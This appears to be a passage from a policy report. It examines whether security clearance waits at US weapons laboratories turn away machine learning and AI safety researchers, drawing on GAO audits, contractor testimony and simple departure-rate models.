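Weapons laboratories screen new hires even for jobs that involve no classified work. Livermore tests new outside hires for drugs, including marijuana, whether or not they need a clearance. Sandia checks their credit and police records. Its New Mexico staff must also pass an Air Force screening, because that site is on Kirtland Air Force Base.

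Sandia interprets the federal restriction on citizens of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia more strictly than the other two laboratories, which accept those who are US permanent residents. In its notice for the AI security postdoc, Sandia says it will not consider citizens of these countries unless they are also US citizens. A Chinese machine learning researcher with a green card could therefore apply for Livermore's AI safety postdoc but not for Sandia's AI security postdoc.

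Comparing the weapons laboratories with Argonne, a DOE laboratory near Chicago that mainly does open science, helps show which clearance rules depend on the site and which depend on the task.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Would it apply to the same task at Argonne? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on citizens of four countries | A law covering weapons laboratories and production sites | No |
| Air Force screening | Sandia's location on a military base | No |
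| Background check for uncleared staff after 179 days | Federal identity rules | Probably |
| Q clearance | Access to most Restricted Data | Yes |
| SCI approval | Access to intelligence information | Yes |

If DOE moved the interpretability project to Argonne, a Chinese citizen on a student visa might be able to join it, though DOE has its own approval process for foreign nationals. Moving the nuclear weapons tests would not help an uncleared researcher, because judging the answers would still require access to Restricted Data. Moving them would also require finding a secure place to do the work.

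Laboratories outside the weapons programme already take part in AI testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced in November 2024 that DOE and ten of its laboratories would join a group testing AI for national security risks. Only three DOE laboratories are weapons laboratories, so at least seven of the ten are not. The group covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as well as nuclear security, so DOE could place some of the open work at sites with fewer entry restrictions.

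DOE's largest new AI programme, the Genesis Mission, will bring open and sensitive research closer together. The executive order that created it, published in the Federal Register, tells the Secretary of Energy to combine the department's resources for it in one secure platform. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says DOE must run the platform under the existing classification rules and vet outside users strictly. Whether a researcher needs a clearance will therefore probably depend on which data they use. OpenAI's December 2025 agreement with DOE on the programme leaves specific projects to later contracts, so it is not yet known how many new jobs will involve classified data.

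## Surveys, hiring records and testimony: do the waits turn candidates away?

The weapons laboratories probably lose some candidates because of the wait for a clearance, but the evidence is too thin to say how many. From fiscal 2018 to 2022, candidates accepted 80 to 93 percent of job offers from the contractors that run NNSA's sites. The contractors named a slow hiring process as one reason for refusals, along with pay and location. Their figures cover all kinds of jobs, and machine learning researchers may turn down offers much more often than the average candidate.

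### What the claim requires

A laboratory loses a candidate to the wait when the delay causes that person to decline the job or leave before the clearance arrives. The candidate might decline on hearing how long a Q clearance takes, accept and then withdraw before starting, or start on unclassified work and quit a few months later. Someone who dislikes the wait but would have chosen a better-paid job anyway doesn't count.

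The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar candidates who faced different waits. Livermore, for example, could compare how often the same job is accepted by people who already hold a Top Secret clearance, which can cut the wait to weeks, and by people who have never held one. Pay, location and publishing rules would be the same for both groups. The comparison would be imperfect because people with a clearance have already shown they are willing to go through the process.

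Records of why people declined or withdrew would be the next best evidence, though candidates may give a polite reason instead of the real one. Surveys of potential applicants are less direct, but only they can include people who never apply because they have heard about the wait. Testimony from employers is weaker still, because employers remember the striking cases and those who testify about clearances usually want the government to speed them up.

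### Offers and staffing at NNSA's sites

The closest thing to a hiring record comes from a GAO audit published in May 2024. The auditors collected workforce data from six contractors at seven sites, including all three weapons laboratories, and interviewed the contractors' representatives. The laboratories employed about three-fifths of the roughly 55,000 people at these sites.

Candidates accepted 80 to 93 percent of offers and declined the other 7 to 20 percent, so the contractors lost at most that share to the wait at this stage. The true share must be lower, because some candidates declined over pay, benefits or location, but GAO does not break down the reasons. "The hiring process taking too long" could also refer to slow interviews or paperwork before the offer, which would affect even jobs that need no clearance.

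The ceiling applies only to the decision to accept or decline the offer. A candidate who accepts in January and withdraws in April would normally still count as an acceptance. If the wait leads people to withdraw mainly after they have accepted, the acceptance rate could be high even though the laboratory lost many of its recruits.

A small field could also have a serious problem with little effect on the average. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 offers, 20 of them to machine learning researchers, and candidates accept 900. If 15 of the 20 researchers declined, their acceptance rate would be 25 percent, but the rate for everyone else would be 91 percent and the overall rate would still be 90 percent. NNSA officials told GAO that they review acceptance rates for critical and hard-to-fill jobs at each site, and generally regard a rate near 80 percent as good. NNSA may therefore already have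 figures that would show whether acceptance rates are lower for AI jobs.

The sites also met or nearly met their overall staffing targets. Six of the seven track planned staffing levels, and each reached at least 93 percent of its plan in every year GAO reviewed. The seventh tracks hiring instead and achieved 115 percent of its goal in fiscal 2022. Five sites had data going back to fiscal 2018, which began with an average Q wait of 385 days, so they nearly filled their plans even when the wait was more than a year.

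This is fairly good evidence that clearances have not caused a general hiring crisis. It is weaker evidence about scarce specialists, because a site can meet its overall hiring target by hiring more people in other fields or by hiring its second-choice candidates. The contractors reported difficulty filling some science and engineering jobs, and officials from three sites said that reaching their targets had taken considerable effort.

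GAO did not publish yearly acceptance rates, so readers cannot compare them with the wait for a Q clearance, which fell sharply over almost the same period. A rise in acceptances as the wait fell would support the claim that long waits turn candidates away, although the pandemic and the strong job market that followed would complicate the comparison.

NNSA lacked some of the most useful data. Its officials told GAO they had heard anecdotes about slow hiring at the sites and wanted to know how long the contractors take to fill certain jobs. NNSA also did not ask the contractors for summaries of their exit surveys, which record why people leave. GAO recommended that NNSA work out what information it needs to oversee recruitment, and NNSA agreed.

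### The 12 percent fall in NNSA's workforce

In October 2026, GAO reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* that NNSA's federal workforce had shrunk by nearly 12 percent, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. That count excludes the contractors' staff, whom GAO puts at about 70,000 and who include almost everyone who works at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The decline is therefore little evidence that people are avoiding nuclear weapons work.

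The causes also have little to do with clearances. NNSA limited its hiring in response to presidential directives, and many employees retired or resigned. A hiring limit reduces the number of offers an employer makes, so it is not evidence of how candidates would have responded to them.

The cuts could still affect the laboratories indirectly. Federal employees decide clearance cases, so losses in NNSA's clearance office could lengthen the wait. Federal employees also review contractors' requests to change pay and benefits. NNSA aims to answer these requests within 60 days, but one contractor told GAO that a decision could take three to six months. The branch that handles the requests was short of staff even before the cuts. A laboratory that wanted to offer machine learning researchers better pay or benefits might therefore have to wait for approval as well as for the researchers' clearances.

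### Studies of the nuclear workforce

Studies of recruitment at NNSA mention clearances, but generally treat them as a lesser problem than pay, careers and working conditions. The most recent is *Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. NNSA's Office of Radiological Security paid for the paper. McAllister interviewed 17 people and held a discussion with 12 participants from industry, universities and the nuclear weapons complex in October 2025. The paper is about people who protect nuclear materials and facilities, so it is only loosely relevant to machine learning researchers. It also draws on a small group of experts, so it cannot show how common any problem is.

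Much of its value lies in the earlier research it brings together. *Evolving the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Barela, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is NNSA's own review of how it works with its contractors. According to McAllister, the review mentioned only in passing how hard it is to get and keep a clearance, along with moral doubts about nuclear weapons, the wish to work from home, and preferences about where to live. It gave more attention to NNSA's control over contractors' pay, poor offices, and the lack of suitable contracts for keeping retiring experts as advisers.

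A 2022 study by the research institute RAND, which McAllister summarises, came closer to supporting the claim. It covered federal employees who buy equipment or do scientific and technical work for the nuclear weapons programme. RAND found that slow federal hiring and the clearance process made it harder to recruit staff and sometimes to keep them. It also named unattractive locations and a lack of awareness of nuclear careers as obstacles. Laboratory contractors do not use the federal hiring process, so only part of this finding applies to them. In a separate study, RAND suggested that bias in the clearance process might keep some people out, and recommended more research.

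Exit surveys give little support to the idea that clearances are the main problem. In 2024 an outside committee that advises NNSA reviewed survey results from its laboratories, plants and other sites. Worries about career progression were a first or second reason for leaving at all of them, and pay was a secondary reason at the laboratories, especially where housing was expensive. But most people who complete an exit survey have probably had their clearance for years, and candidates who withdrew before their first day of work would not receive a survey.

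GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), a companion audit of NNSA's federal workforce, found a similar pattern. Its auditors interviewed officials from 23 NNSA offices and grouped the difficulties they described under workload, pay and location. Officials in more than half the offices mentioned pay, and a similar share mentioned workload or staffing. These officials recruit for government posts, many in management and contracting, so their experience may differ from that of a laboratory group hiring a machine learning researcher.

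The laboratory directors have also emphasised other problems. Ambrose (2024), in *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*, reported that the heads of all three weapons laboratories wanted to retain more staff after a surge in hiring and to renew their scientific facilities. The surge suggests that the laboratories could recruit in large numbers, but it probably coincided in part with the short Q waits of 2022 and early 2023, so it does not show how well they can recruit when the wait is longer.

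At a 2025 hearing, the nominee for NNSA's second-highest post called recruiting and keeping highly skilled technical staff the agency's biggest workforce challenge, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex. The number of such staff the laboratories will need is unclear. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) found that NNSA had collected the sites' estimates of their scientific workforce needs for the next 20 years but had not fully analysed them.

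### Testimony from defense contractors

The strongest statements that waiting drives candidates away come from the defense industry during the backlog of 2018. That March, Jane Chappell, a vice president at the weapons manufacturer Raytheon, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the industry was losing talented people because of the delays. She reported in *Statement of Jane Chappell* (2018) that nearly 4,300 of Raytheon's roughly 64,000 employees were waiting for a first clearance, and that in 2017 its employees had waited an average of 252 days for a Secret clearance and 500 for a Top Secret one.

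The company's missile business had a rolling backlog of 400 to 500 new hires who could not start their jobs. In Chappell's own unit, almost 300 software and systems engineers were waiting. These engineers are the closest match in her testimony to machine learning researchers, because other employers wanted their technical skills.

These numbers don't measure how many people gave up waiting. A rolling backlog can stay the same size whether people leave it because they were cleared or because they took another job. To separate the two, Raytheon would have had to report how many people joined the queue and how many of them were eventually cleared.

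Chappell said that candidates for manufacturing jobs often took other work because they could not afford months without pay. This is direct testimony that waits cause employers to lose recruits, and the explanation is plausible. It applies most clearly to people who earn nothing until they are cleared. A machine learning researcher who draws a laboratory salary while waiting does not face this problem, but one whose start date depends on the clearance would face a milder version of it.

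Neither of her two most detailed stories is about a candidate who gave up because of the wait. One recent graduate moved across the country to Tucson for a job at Raytheon and, when the clearance process delayed the start date, waited and worked at a gas station. The other, a junior software engineer, left Raytheon after receiving a clearance. A competitor had offered a 15 percent raise, a $20,000 signing bonus, $20,000 in stock, a 20 percent annual performance bonus, and another $25,000 a year for keeping the clearance.

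The second story suggests that a long wait can also give candidates a reason to stay until they are cleared. According to Chappell, employers were paying 10 to 15 percent more to people who already had a clearance, because clearances were slow to obtain. A new hire who expected that premium might put up with a long wait and then leave. The premium would matter less to a researcher whose alternative was an AI company that does not need cleared staff.

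ManTech, a technology contractor, told the same committee that the backlog had left the government short of contractor experts and that the wait had in many cases reached nearly 600 days. But a backlog can cause a shortage of cleared staff even if no candidate gives up waiting. At a later hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), a speaker recalled that a Top Secret clearance had taken about two years on average at the height of the backlog. By any of these accounts, applicants then waited several times longer than the 141 days that a Q clearance took in late 2025, so the same candidates might well accept today's wait.

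Brigadier General Dennis Crall, then the Pentagon's deputy principal cyber adviser, made a more cautious version of the argument about technical staff. He told a House subcommittee that IT specialists held up by clearances might lose interest, but he gave no numbers (Defense One, 2019). More recently, ClearanceJobs argued that every extra day matters when employers are competing for cleared staff, but it relied on processing times, which don't show whether candidates withdrew.

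### How the departure rate changes the answer

The effect of the wait depends on how quickly people leave while they are waiting. Chappell's testimony leaves that rate unknown, and GAO's audit does not provide it for the laboratories either. The following figures are hypothetical. They assume that the same percentage of the remaining candidates leaves each month:

share remaining = (1 − monthly departure rate)^months

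| Length of wait | 1% leave each month | 5% leave each month | 10% leave each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 months (about the L wait in early 2025) | 97% | 85% | 71% |
| 4.6 months (about the Q wait in late 2025) | 95% | 79% | 62% |
| 6 months (about the Q wait in early 2025) | 94% | 74% | 53% |
| 7.1 months (the investigation alone for the slowest tenth of Top Secret-level cases, spring 2026) | 93% | 69% | 47% |

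If a laboratory needed ten cleared researchers and the wait was six months, it would have to recruit about 11 people at the lowest departure rate, 1 percent a month, and 19 at the highest, 10 percent a month. Cutting the wait to 4.6 months would keep about one more candidate in every hundred at the lowest rate, and eight or nine more at the highest. A laboratory director could reasonably regard the wait as a minor nuisance at the lowest rate and a major obstacle at the highest.

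GAO's attrition figures roughly indicate how high the monthly quit rate among waiting employees could plausibly be for the workforce as a whole. Attrition at the sites was about 8 percent in fiscal 2023, or 0.7 percent a month. Suppose a site with 10,000 employees hired 1,000 people that year, who all started work immediately and waited 3.6 months for a Q clearance, about the average in early 2023. If 10 percent of those waiting left each month, about 310 would quit before they were cleared. At 8 percent attrition, the site would lose about 800 employees in total, and at most sites between 200 and 400 of them would be retiring. The waiting employees would then make up more than half of those who left for other reasons.

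A rate that high is therefore unlikely across all new hires who have started work. Five percent a month would mean about 170 departures, which fits the total more easily. Neither calculation rules out a high rate among machine learning researchers, because there are too few of them to affect a whole site's attrition. These figures exclude people who withdraw before their first day.

Some candidates may also be more likely to leave than others. Suppose half are committed to weapons work and never leave, while the other half leave at 20 percent a month. The laboratory loses 10 percent of the group in the first month, as in the last column of the table. After six months, however, 63 percent remain instead of 53, because many of the people most likely to leave have already gone. Shortening the wait from 6 months to 3.2 would keep about 11 more candidates in every hundred, compared with 18 if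 everyone were equally likely to leave. A laboratory would therefore need to know when candidates leave, as well as how many, to estimate the effect of a shorter wait.

Letting recruits start useful unclassified research while they wait for clearance can reduce the departure rate. Someone waiting at home, with no salary from the laboratory and no colleagues there, has more reason to consider other offers than someone who would have to give up an interesting job. If starting early reduced departures from 10 percent a month to 1 percent, 94 of every 100 recruits would still be there after six months instead of 53. Halving the wait to three months without an early start would keep only 73.

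NNSA has used this approach for physicists, chemists and engineers. When a senator asked how Los Alamos and Sandia could compete with the private sector, Frank Klotz, then head of the agency, pointed to a fund that laboratory directors can spend on exploratory research. He said the fund let new graduates work at the laboratories while they waited for their clearances, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 9*. McAllister also lists early applications and better planning of unclassified work among the recommended practices for interns.

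The quality of the interim work matters, though. Raytheon also started people before they were cleared, but Chappell admitted that the unclassified tasks were not what they had joined the company to do. A machine learning researcher who spent five months on training courses might be almost as likely to leave as one waiting at home, while one who could publish a paper in that time would have much less reason to go.

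### Competing offers

Suppose a researcher has an offer from Livermore for a job that requires a Q clearance, and another from an AI company that wants an answer in two weeks and can start the researcher a month later. At the average processing speed of late 2025, the researcher could not begin classified work at Livermore for at least four and a half months. The researcher has to choose long before the clearance arrives, based on the expected wait, so a laboratory that overstates the wait could lose someone who would have been cleared quickly.

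Officials at one NNSA site told GAO that candidates often have more than one offer, which makes it important to match competitors' pay. The wait for a clearance is a second disadvantage, because it gives other employers several months to make a better offer after the candidate accepts. How serious this is for AI jobs depends on how fast companies hire and whether they keep pursuing people who have turned them down.

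The laboratory can reduce the disadvantage by offering an early start. If the researcher could begin at Livermore in the same month as at the company, they would be comparing two jobs, one of them restricted for a while. Without an early start, they would also have to consider several months of lost salary.

### Other reasons for declining

Several other explanations fit the same evidence, and most would remain even if DOE could grant a clearance in a day. Pay has the best support. All six contractors told GAO that limits on pay and benefits made it hard to compete, and one said that it could match private companies' base salaries but not their bonuses and stock options. Location also has good support, since contractors complained of remote sites, expensive housing and fewer chances to work from home. The citizenship rule shrinks the pool of candidates, but it cannot explain why eligible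 people turn down offers. Limits on publishing could deter researchers who want an academic reputation, and would apply for as long as they did classified work. Drug rules probably put off some applicants. Participants in McAllister's discussion reported more failed background checks because of drug use, but for security jobs at civilian nuclear power plants. The effect of intrusive questions is harder to separate from that of the wait because both are part of the same process, and a candidate may mention the delay to avoid discussing a private matter. The evidence on pay and location covers the laboratories' whole workforce, so it does not show which of these reasons matters most to machine learning researchers.

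### Fear of refusal and uncertainty about the date

Most people who apply for a clearance get one. At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews proposed denials for defense contractor staff, said that 98 percent of all applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Given that figure, a typical candidate has little reason to turn down a job for fear of being denied a clearance.

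The 98 percent figure comes from the Defense Department, so DOE's rate could be different. It also combines new applicants with people who already had a clearance and were being checked again. If half of the cases were reinvestigations and 99 percent of those succeeded, the rate for new applicants would be 97 percent. Employers also screen candidates before sponsoring them, as Chappell said Raytheon did, and people who expect to be refused may not apply, so a researcher picked at random from a conference would have a lower chance of success.

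Defense Department contractor employees also have some protection against mistaken refusals. Before denying a clearance, the department must set out its reasons in writing, and the hearings office checks them. According to NISPPAC's minutes, the office reviewed 1,024 of these statements over the previous year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. DOE applicants do not benefit from this check because DOE has its own procedure for contested cases.

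Uncertainty about when a clearance will arrive affects many more people than refusal does. If about 2 percent of applicants are refused, an applicant is five times as likely to be in the slowest tenth of cases as to be refused. The slowest investigations take more than three times as long as the rest, and candidates usually cannot know in advance which group they will be in.

This makes it hard to plan a move, give notice on a lease or answer another employer. The graduate who worked at the gas station had already moved to Tucson when the start date slipped. A fixed delay of five months might have been easier, because the graduate could have put off the move or found a better temporary job. McAllister also cites a commentary by a recruitment specialist in the civilian nuclear industry, who thought plenty of candidates were interested but that delays, limited information and poor communication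 kept skilled people out.

If uncertainty is a large part of the problem, better information could help even when the process gets no faster. DCSA told NISPPAC in March 2026 that it had begun sending applicants automated emails about their cases and had introduced an online portal to keep them informed. A laboratory could add its own estimate, based on how long recent hires with similar backgrounds had waited. For a candidate with a simple case, an estimate of three or four months might make the offer acceptable. A candidate with years of foreign residence might get a longer estimate, but could at least ask, before accepting, to start on unclassified work.
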